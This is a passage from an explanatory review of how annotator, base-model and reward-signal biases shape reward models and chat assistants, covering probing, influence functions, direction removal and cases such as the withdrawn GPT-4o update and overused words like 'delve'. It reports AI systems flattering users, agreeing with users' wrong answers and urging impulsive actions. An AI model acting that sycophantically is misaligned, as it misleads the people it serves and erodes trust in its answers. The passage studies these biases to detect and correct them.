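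The correlations fit this reading. On the counterfactual pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the signs differ. On average, the model tended to favor responses with these attributes, while the people in the experiment tended to choose against them. Those people were not the annotators who had labeled Skywork, though, and some of Skywork's labels may not have come from people at all, because it combines datasets from several sources.

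### A reward model before and after

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) could separate a dataset's effect on a reward model from what the model had learned earlier. It used two public reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. The first was trained on three datasets for tasks such as summarizing, and the second on those three plus the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

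GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the regression

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error,

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. They call β the feature imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds to an answer's score when the prompt and all the other features stay the same.

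The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the reward for eloquence was present before training on the HH-RLHF labels and shrank afterwards. An auditor who examined only the second model would have found that it rewards eloquence and might have attributed this to the people who labeled HH-RLHF.

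The first model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen in 57% of pairs, and the second did so in 74%. In the remaining 26%, the second model favored the answer people had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the first model had agreed with people and the second did not, so training on the votes moved the model away from people's choices in those pairs.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with 26% of single votes if people split 74 to 26 on every pair. Many pairs were close, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the pairs. When it did find one, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched it, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some of the labels that neither reward model matched may be wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo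 and the reward models could also share a mistake, since they learned from similar text.

The second model was sensitive to tone as well. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the rejected answer rose by about 13%.

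### Whose opinions the scores match

Opinion is harder to audit than style because there is no right answer to compare with. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys and recorded their scores for each possible answer. It converted the scores for each question into shares by dividing e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all the answers, then measured how far these shares were from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

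How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the groups ranked in a similar order from closest match to weakest across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

The consistent order of the groups may partly come from the measure. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would come closest to the groups whose members were most evenly divided, so all such models would rank the groups in the same order. The survey respondents also had no part in training these models. A close match with a group therefore doesn't show that members of that group, or people who think like them, labeled the data.

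### Testing whether the labels are the cause

An attribute can correlate with both people's votes and a reward model's scores without the votes having caused the model's tilt. That tilt may come from the pretraining of the underlying language model. The attribute may also correlate with something the researchers didn't measure, as jargon may with expertise. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be what moved annotators, but note that a model can learn a feature from the votes either way. To test whether the votes are the cause, researchers have to change some labels and retrain the model.

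Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena's votes against refusals. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models on which guessing would score 25%. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other skills did not change significantly.

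Only the labels differed between the two training runs, so they caused the difference in scores. But swapping a label both removes a preference against refusing and adds one for it. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead would have shown how much of the original model's poor score came from the human labels and how much of the gain came from the swapped labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by adding labeled pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute taught the models to associate the attribute with rejected answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

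| Attribute | Change in how often models favored it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement seems to have risen slightly, because the models had not favored those attributes more than people did. The added pairs penalize an attribute whether or not people like it, so a developer needs to measure people's preferences before deciding what to correct.

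### Tracing a score to particular labels

Influence functions estimate how changing a training label would change a model, without retraining it. Retraining after every label change would be far too slow a way to find which of thousands of votes caused a bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied influence functions to reward models.

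Suppose training gave one vote, d, slightly more weight. The model's parameters would move by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇ℓ(d). Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on that vote, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves, and so how strongly the other votes resist the move. To see whether the move does harm, the researchers check its effect on the loss L over a small set of trusted comparisons:

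influence of d = −∇L · H⁻¹∇ℓ(d).

A positive value means that giving the vote more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Researchers can also replace L with any other number the model produces. If they used the score gap between the long and short versions of a counterfactual pair, for instance, the formula would estimate how much each vote contributed to the model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

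H has a row and a column for every trained parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. Min and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the gradients and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

To test the method, they flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to favor the longer answer. Their trusted set was 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short. Ranking the labels by influence identified the flipped ones with an AUC of 0.80, while methods that look for unusual examples or uncertain predictions reached about 0.6. For labels flipped to favor sycophancy, the AUC was 0.711. About 50 trusted comparisons were enough for accurate detection.

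When biased labels are rare, an AUC of 0.80 still leaves a lot of checking to do. A method with that AUC might catch roughly half of the 984 flipped labels while wrongly flagging 12% of the other 14,016. The developer would then have to review about 2,170 labels, of which fewer than a quarter would be biased. Labels tilted by a real annotator's mild taste for length look like ordinary close decisions, so they would probably be harder to find than these flipped ones.

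The choice of trusted comparisons matters even more. When Min and colleagues used a trusted set in which the better answers were long, the AUC fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. The method ranked the votes that favored length as helpful and many of the unaltered votes as harmful. Influence functions can trace a reward model's behavior back to individual votes, but which votes count as biased depends on the comparisons the developer chose to trust.

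## Looking for annotator bias inside reward models

Influence functions connect a reward model's scores to particular votes without examining the layers in between. The sparse autoencoders that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data describe the answers, not the reward model. Researchers who look inside the model must determine whether it encodes an attribute such as length, whether its score depends on that attribute, and whether the annotators' labels caused the dependence. A reward model can encode length without using it, and if its score does depend on length, the dependence could come from pretraining or from a developer's attempt to correct an earlier bias.

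### Finding an attribute in the activations

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, which tests whether reward models encode harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained linear probes on a frozen reward model's last-layer activations to predict each answer's rating, using ratings from two existing datasets. Each task has an easy version with two classes, such as "succinct" and "verbose", and a hard version with three.

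The reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% on the easy tasks, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations. But they had trained their baselines as reward models too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the language model encoded before it was trained on any votes.

The verbosity scores are also less informative than they look. Three reward models from different developers, with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 82.2% on the easy version, and five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. The classifiers would produce identical scores like these if they gave every answer the most common label, which requires no information from the activations.

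Even a probe that clearly beat this rate would show only that the model encodes verbosity. Wang and colleagues try to measure what the score relies on by grouping activations by rating and calculating a new answer's distance from each group's center. This distance doesn't account for the readout weights, which turn the activations into a score. Suppose the last layer holds two numbers, one for quality and one for length, and the readout weights are (1, 0). Raising the length number from 0 to 10 moves the activations a long way but leaves the score unchanged.

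Some reward models have named outputs that seem to make probing unnecessary. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 outputs, or heads, with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its developers took an existing reward model, froze its hidden layers and used linear regression to fit the heads to ratings from eight datasets. An additional small network weights the heads for each prompt.

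Each head is therefore a linear probe, and its name only identifies the ratings its developers fitted it to. If correct answers usually got high ratings for helpfulness, the helpfulness head may mostly measure correctness. Testing whether a head measures the attribute it is named after requires pairs of answers whose ratings differ on that attribute and match on the others. Ordinary preference pairs are a poor test because accuracy, tone and length all vary at once, so a head could measure verbosity perfectly and still fail to predict which answer people chose.

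### Subtracting a direction

To learn whether a reward model's score depends on an attribute, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three came from Skywork, one from AllenAI, and an older one from OpenAssistant.

To find a direction for length, they took long and short correct answers to the same questions, averaged the last-layer activations of each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to a length of one gives a direction p. They then replaced the activations h with

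h − (p · h) p,

which removes whatever lies along p, and passed the result to the usual readout.

Suppose again that the last layer holds one number for quality and one for length, but that the readout weights are now w = (1, 0.5). The length direction is p = (0, 1).

| Answer | Activations | Score | Activations after removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and short | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
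| Worse and long | (2, 4) | 4 | (2, 0) | 2 |

Before the removal, the worse answer wins because it is long. Afterwards, only quality counts.

This works only if the estimate of p reflects length alone. If the long answers used to find the direction were also better, p might come out as (0.6, 0.8). Two answers of equal length whose quality differs by 1 would differ in score by only 0.4, because the subtraction also removes part of the quality signal. Fein and colleagues reduced this risk by using correct answers in both sets.

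If the readout is linear, removing p from the activations gives the same scores as removing it from the readout weights, which changes w from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0) in the example. A successful removal shows that the score depended on p, but not whether preference training changed the hidden layers or only the readout.

### Length and hedging

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used grade-school math problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both averaged under 200 words), and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. If length had no effect, both correct versions would beat the wrong answer equally often. The table shows how often each correct version beat the wrong answer before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

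| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model had the familiar bias toward long answers, and without that bias it did no better than guessing. The four newer models penalized length. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A reward model can therefore have the opposite bias from its annotators.

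Removing the direction also changed the correlation between score and length on other text. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the OpenAssistant model. In the AllenAI model it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which makes sense if the removal cancelled a penalty on length. The five models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

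Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many answers. When each reward model chose among 64 answers to new math problems, removing a length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%.

The reward models also penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", it outscored a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Removing a hedging direction nearly eliminated this penalty. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama model had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one more than 98% of the time, whether or not it ranked the question's answers correctly. After the removal, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% on those it got wrong.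 The last layer had encoded some information about how reliable the model's judgment was, but the penalty on hedging had masked it.

A similar removal reduced some models' preference for options in certain list positions, such as the last, but barely changed it in other models.

### Biases entangled with useful information

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question, as if the user had proposed it. Models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without the suggestion. The researchers then estimated a direction that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and removed that direction.

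On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, this reduced the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On math questions, the AllenAI model's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and it agreed with wrong ones more often than before.

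Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with incorrect ones. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones. They conclude that sycophancy is more complex than length. But agreement itself may be as simple a direction as length, and the difficulty may lie in detecting when the user is wrong. An intervention would have to do this to remove only harmful agreement.

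Stated confidence raises a milder version of the same problem. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the level each model preferred correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in its Llama model, where the preference had already carried useful information. Subtracting only half of the component along each direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

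Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to writing style as resistant to linear correction. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, relative to other language models, and correlated this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with a maximum of 0.37. One suggested cause is that reward models learn the style of the language models whose answers fill preference datasets. But this can't explain why OpenAssistant's 2023 reward model also gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, which came out the following year. The evidence that style resists correction is also weak, because after the researchers removed one direction, classifiers could separate styles with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62, closer to chance than some of the results for length.

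### Contributions from earlier layers

Removing a direction from the last layer does not show where in the network the preference forms. Nadaf (2026) works backward from the readout in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to a running total. The readout multiplies the final total by w, so the score splits into one contribution per block, equal to w times that block's output.

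A block that contributes a lot to the difference in score may not be needed to produce it. Nadaf tested this by patching, or copying one block's activations from the rejected answer into the model while it processes the chosen one. The test measures how much the score changes. For one pair of answers, the last feed-forward block in an earlier Skywork model contributed most to the difference in score, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points. Over all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the effect of patching averaged −0.26 in this model and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

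These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model. Everything later in the network depends on the first layer, so patching that layer comes close to swapping one answer for the other, and a large effect there doesn't show that the preference is located in it. To locate a preference for length, researchers would have to patch between versions of an answer that differ only in length.

Nadaf also estimated directions for agreement and verbosity and compared them with the Skywork model's readout weights. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine with the readout weights was 0.34 for agreement and 0.32 for verbosity, far above the roughly 0.016 typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The model therefore at first appears to reward both attributes.

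Other results in the same study make this doubtful. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet their directions both had positive cosines of about 0.25, so the directions may share something unrelated to their names, such as better writing in the examples used to find them. In direct comparisons, the model scored sycophantic and longer answers lower, although Nadaf used only two or three pairs for each attribute. Adding each direction to the activations raised the score almost exactly in proportion to its cosine. Any linear readout guarantees this, so the intervention adds little evidence beyond the cosines.

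### What the base model contributes

The main alternative explanation for a bias in a reward model is its base model, the pretrained language model it was built from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the same developer's model built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

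Some of the lowest scores went to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that this comes from the preference data, because annotators reject unsafe answers and those answers mention these groups disproportionately often. If so, the model would learn to devalue these words even if annotators judged every answer correctly.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the contrast between love and freedom more systematically. It used expert-compiled lists of words for agency (individual goals such as success) and communion (relationships such as friendship). When asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Asking for the worst thing reversed the pattern.

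The difference was already present in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before anyone turned them into reward models. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the researchers calculated

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The log ratio alone would give a rise in a token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million the same weight as a rise from 0.5% to 50%. Multiplying by the average probability reduces the first value almost to zero and gives about 1.2 for the second. By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

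Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes the difference by training a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for some agency words and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words. The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

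They also trained pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The gap shrank with more data, and mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both with that much data. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

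Each pair of models learned from identical votes, so the votes can't explain why the two ended up different, though they did move the two closer together. The experiment covers only two values, mostly in one-word answers, so the votes may matter more or less for other attributes. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models for sycophancy. The models share a training pipeline, but the Qwen 8B model favored the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, the Llama 8B model 31%, and the smaller Qwen model 43%, so both model family and size may matter.

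### Isolating the annotators

The most direct way to see what preference training changes would be to track the directions for length or sycophancy during training. Fein and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Nadaf all examined finished reward models, and none reports comparing activations before and after training. Christian and colleagues compared models throughout training but measured only their outputs. They have published their checkpoints, so another team could run padded and unpadded answers through each one and check whether the length direction, the readout, or both changed.

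To attribute a bias to annotators, a study has to train copies of the same base model on the same items and change only who labels them. The copies should also start with the same readout weights and see the items in the same order. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much two copies differ by chance.

Suppose copies trained on one group's labels give padded answers an average advantage of 0.9, copies trained on another group's labels give them 0.5, and repeated runs differ by about 0.1. The 0.4 difference then comes from the labelers. The remaining 0.5 could come from the base model, the items, or a preference for longer answers that both groups share.

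Laubrock's experiment on who wrote a German news text had this structure, but one set of labels came from an artificial rule instead of a second group of people. MultiPref already contains preference votes from experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons, so researchers could train one reward model on each group's votes without collecting new labels.

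## What deployed assistants show about biased feedback

Companies that run chat assistants have the labelers' votes and can retrain the models, so they could compare groups of labelers, but they rarely publish such tests. Most evidence from released assistants comes from users noticing a recurring behavior and someone then looking for its cause in the training.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

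In a shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second account, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or by other models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the model's memory of users and its training data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

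Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 1 point above. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.1, the flattering reply is 0.35 points behind. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1 points ahead, although users like flattery no more than before. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues shows that training can then turn that small advantage into a large change in behaviour.

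The first account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second describes a new reward signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before added a reward based on these ratings. He called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

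The withdrawal is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, because the previous version gave more balanced replies. It is weaker evidence that users' ratings were responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with only that signal removed, and neither account reports such a test.

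### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had in-house experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the experts felt the model was slightly off, but the users in the trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two replies users prefer. If users reward agreement in the ratings used to train a model, they will probably also reward it in the ratings used to test the model.

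Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to its experts' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a rating of a single reply can't measure.

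A user who presses thumbs-up is rating a single reply, often about their own plans or beliefs, whereas a paid annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, usually under instructions. Without a second answer for comparison, a good rating may only mean that the question was easy. Rating is also optional, so the users who do it may differ from those who don't.

Users also write the prompts whose replies they rate, and Shapira and colleagues expected this to worsen the bias toward agreement. The GPT-4o case fits that expectation but doesn't test it, because there were no outside annotators for comparison. LMArena voters' dislike of refusals had already shown that what users enjoy can differ from what a developer wants. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, had discouraged sycophancy, so users' taste for agreement was a bias by that standard.

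### "Delve" and other favourite words

Chat assistants also overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words. Each had become much more common without an obvious reason, such as a new scientific topic. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts from summaries of real papers, it also used each word more than people did.

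They found little sign that the words came from ordinary training text, since ChatGPT used them far more often than Wikipedia, news reports or scientific abstracts did. They then measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and preference training, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts clearly better than the human ones, while the base version predicted them slightly worse. This counts against causes the two versions share, such as architecture. But ChatGPT's writing differs from people's in many ways besides these words, and the comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of fine-tuning.

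Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", they tended to choose the other one, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI. ChatGPT's original annotators would have had no such association. The researchers had also used ChatGPT to insert the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

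Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided forced insertions by having two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-abstracts. The base version used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned version, whose training included DPO, used it 124.9 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, though 0.6 is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

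The researchers then had the tuned version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords. They picked 30 pairs in which the abstracts were similar in length but one had many more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the annotators AI companies often hire. Participants chose the abstract with more favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, using a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent.

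The ratings were not independent, because each person judged up to 20 pairs and everyone's pairs came from the same set of 30. A second analysis accounts for this, but its reported significance is for a preference different from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a result 2.4 points above 50%.

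Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain most of the overuse. A 52.4% share of votes means odds of 1.1 to 1. With a β of 0.1, as in the signature experiment, ideal preference training would raise those odds to the tenth power. That would multiply the likelihood of the word-heavy abstract relative to the other by about 2.6, while use of "underscore" rose 29-fold. The comparison is rough, because the votes concern whole abstracts and developers may train on preferences more than once.

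The experiment is hard to apply to "delve" for two reasons. First, the researchers removed every abstract that contained any of the 21 best-known AI words, so participants never judged "delve". Second, "nuanced", which had the largest percentage rise, seemed to put participants off. Participants chose the word-heavy abstract in 46.6% of comparisons where it contained "nuanced" and in 54.5% of the others. They may have recognised "nuanced" as an AI word too, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data.

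Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried annotators might treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Their experiment may have missed some of this effect because they excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. Real annotators under time pressure could behave more like the excluded participants.

### Other explanations for the words

The journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* in 2024 that AI assistants picked up "delve" from African workers, because the word is common in Nigerian business English. He was referring to example conversations the workers wrote as well as their judgments, so even if he were right, preference votes might not be the cause. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was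 most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Juzek and Ward checked a smaller collection and found no variety of English in which the overused words were especially common. Neither collection focuses on business writing, so Hern's suggestion isn't ruled out, but it has little support.

A stronger alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before any preference training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To find where in training such favourites appear, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage. The last column of the table shows how often each copy's answers to 96 one-word prompts, such as "Name a tree", matched the most common answer among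 the 105 models.

| Training stage | Picks "serendipity" | Gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 54% |
| DPO | 7% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% | 57% |

"Serendipity" first appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made it rarer. This weakens the argument from Llama, because Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two versions mainly to preference training, since no other step is known to cause overuse. Parikh's evidence is also limited, because it comes from one-word replies rather than prose. The base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, so part of the jump came from learning to answer the question at all. The drop after DPO is also weak evidence about human annotators, because the preference data came partly from a GPT model acting as judge, according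 to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

Pretraining may also contribute. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines another habit, correcting a phrase for emphasis, and suggests that assistants picked it up from advertising copy on the web, an explanation it calls plausible but unmeasured. Evidence from other languages doesn't settle whether annotators are responsible. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists "emphasize" among the words that AI overuses most in English, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that a verb with a similar meaning appears on the lists for 24 of the 34 languages. English-speaking annotators could have caused this if their preferences carried over into other languages, but English fine-tuning examples could have caused it too.

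### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a single reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, mostly in metaphors. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

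The playful instructions explained some of this, so the investigators also looked at the rewards. They compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This comparison comes closer to showing a cause than anything in the GPT-4o accounts, because it identifies one signal and holds the task constant. The outputs could still have differed in other ways, such as how playful they were.

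OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without them. This would happen if training had raised the score for "goblin" by a fixed amount regardless of the prompt. Adding a constant to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context. Other changes inside the network could have the same effect, and OpenAI reports no measurements of activations.

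The habit also spread through the training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It explains that reusing a model's outputs as training examples can reinforce a habit that an earlier reward created. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words from its data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

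OpenAI does not say whether the scores behind the reward came from people or a model. They could have come from a reward model trained on annotators' votes, or from a language model judging how well each answer fitted a description of the personality. The case shows that a biased reward can give a released model a lasting habit, but it doesn't establish that the bias came from annotators.

### Private votes and closed models

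Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanations, because the ratings and reward scores are private. They can't measure how strongly users favoured agreeable replies or retrain the model with one change at a time. They also can't compare the two GPT-4o versions' activations on counterfactual pairs, so they don't know whether the update created a new feature for flattery or gave more influence to an existing one.

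Llama's weights are public, so researchers could look for changes in its hidden layers between the base and tuned versions. But several stages of training separate the two versions, and Juzek and Ward point out that even developers of open models keep their annotators' identities secret. OLMo is better suited to such a study because it has published training data and a saved copy after each stage, but a model supplied some of its preference labels.

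## The same bias under different kinds of label

Developers choose what kind of label to collect, and some errors reach a model through one kind of label but not through another. To see which, suppose that an annotator perceives an item with true value q as

q + c + b·a.

The variable q is the quality of an answer or the position of a point in an image. The constant offset c is the same for every item. It is 1 for an annotator who scores everything one point too high, and 2 for one who clicks two pixels too far right. The attribute bias b applies only to items with the attribute a, such as long answers.

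Ratings and placed points include both of the annotator's errors, so a network that fits them learns both. A 5-point scale hides part of the offset, though, because an annotator who is one point too generous can't give a 6, so answers that deserve a 4 and answers that deserve a 5 both get a 5.

An offset that affects every rating equally often does little harm to an assistant trained on the scores, because adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which answers training favours. It matters if the developer uses a cutoff, such as keeping every answer that scores at least 4. Offsets also matter if a generous annotator rates all of one chatbot's answers and a strict annotator rates all of another's, because the difference between the annotators then looks like a difference between the chatbots.

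### What subtraction removes

When one annotator compares items A and B, the choice depends on the difference between the two perceived values:

(q(A) + c + b·a(A)) − (q(B) + c + b·a(B)) = q(A) − q(B) + b[a(A) − a(B)].

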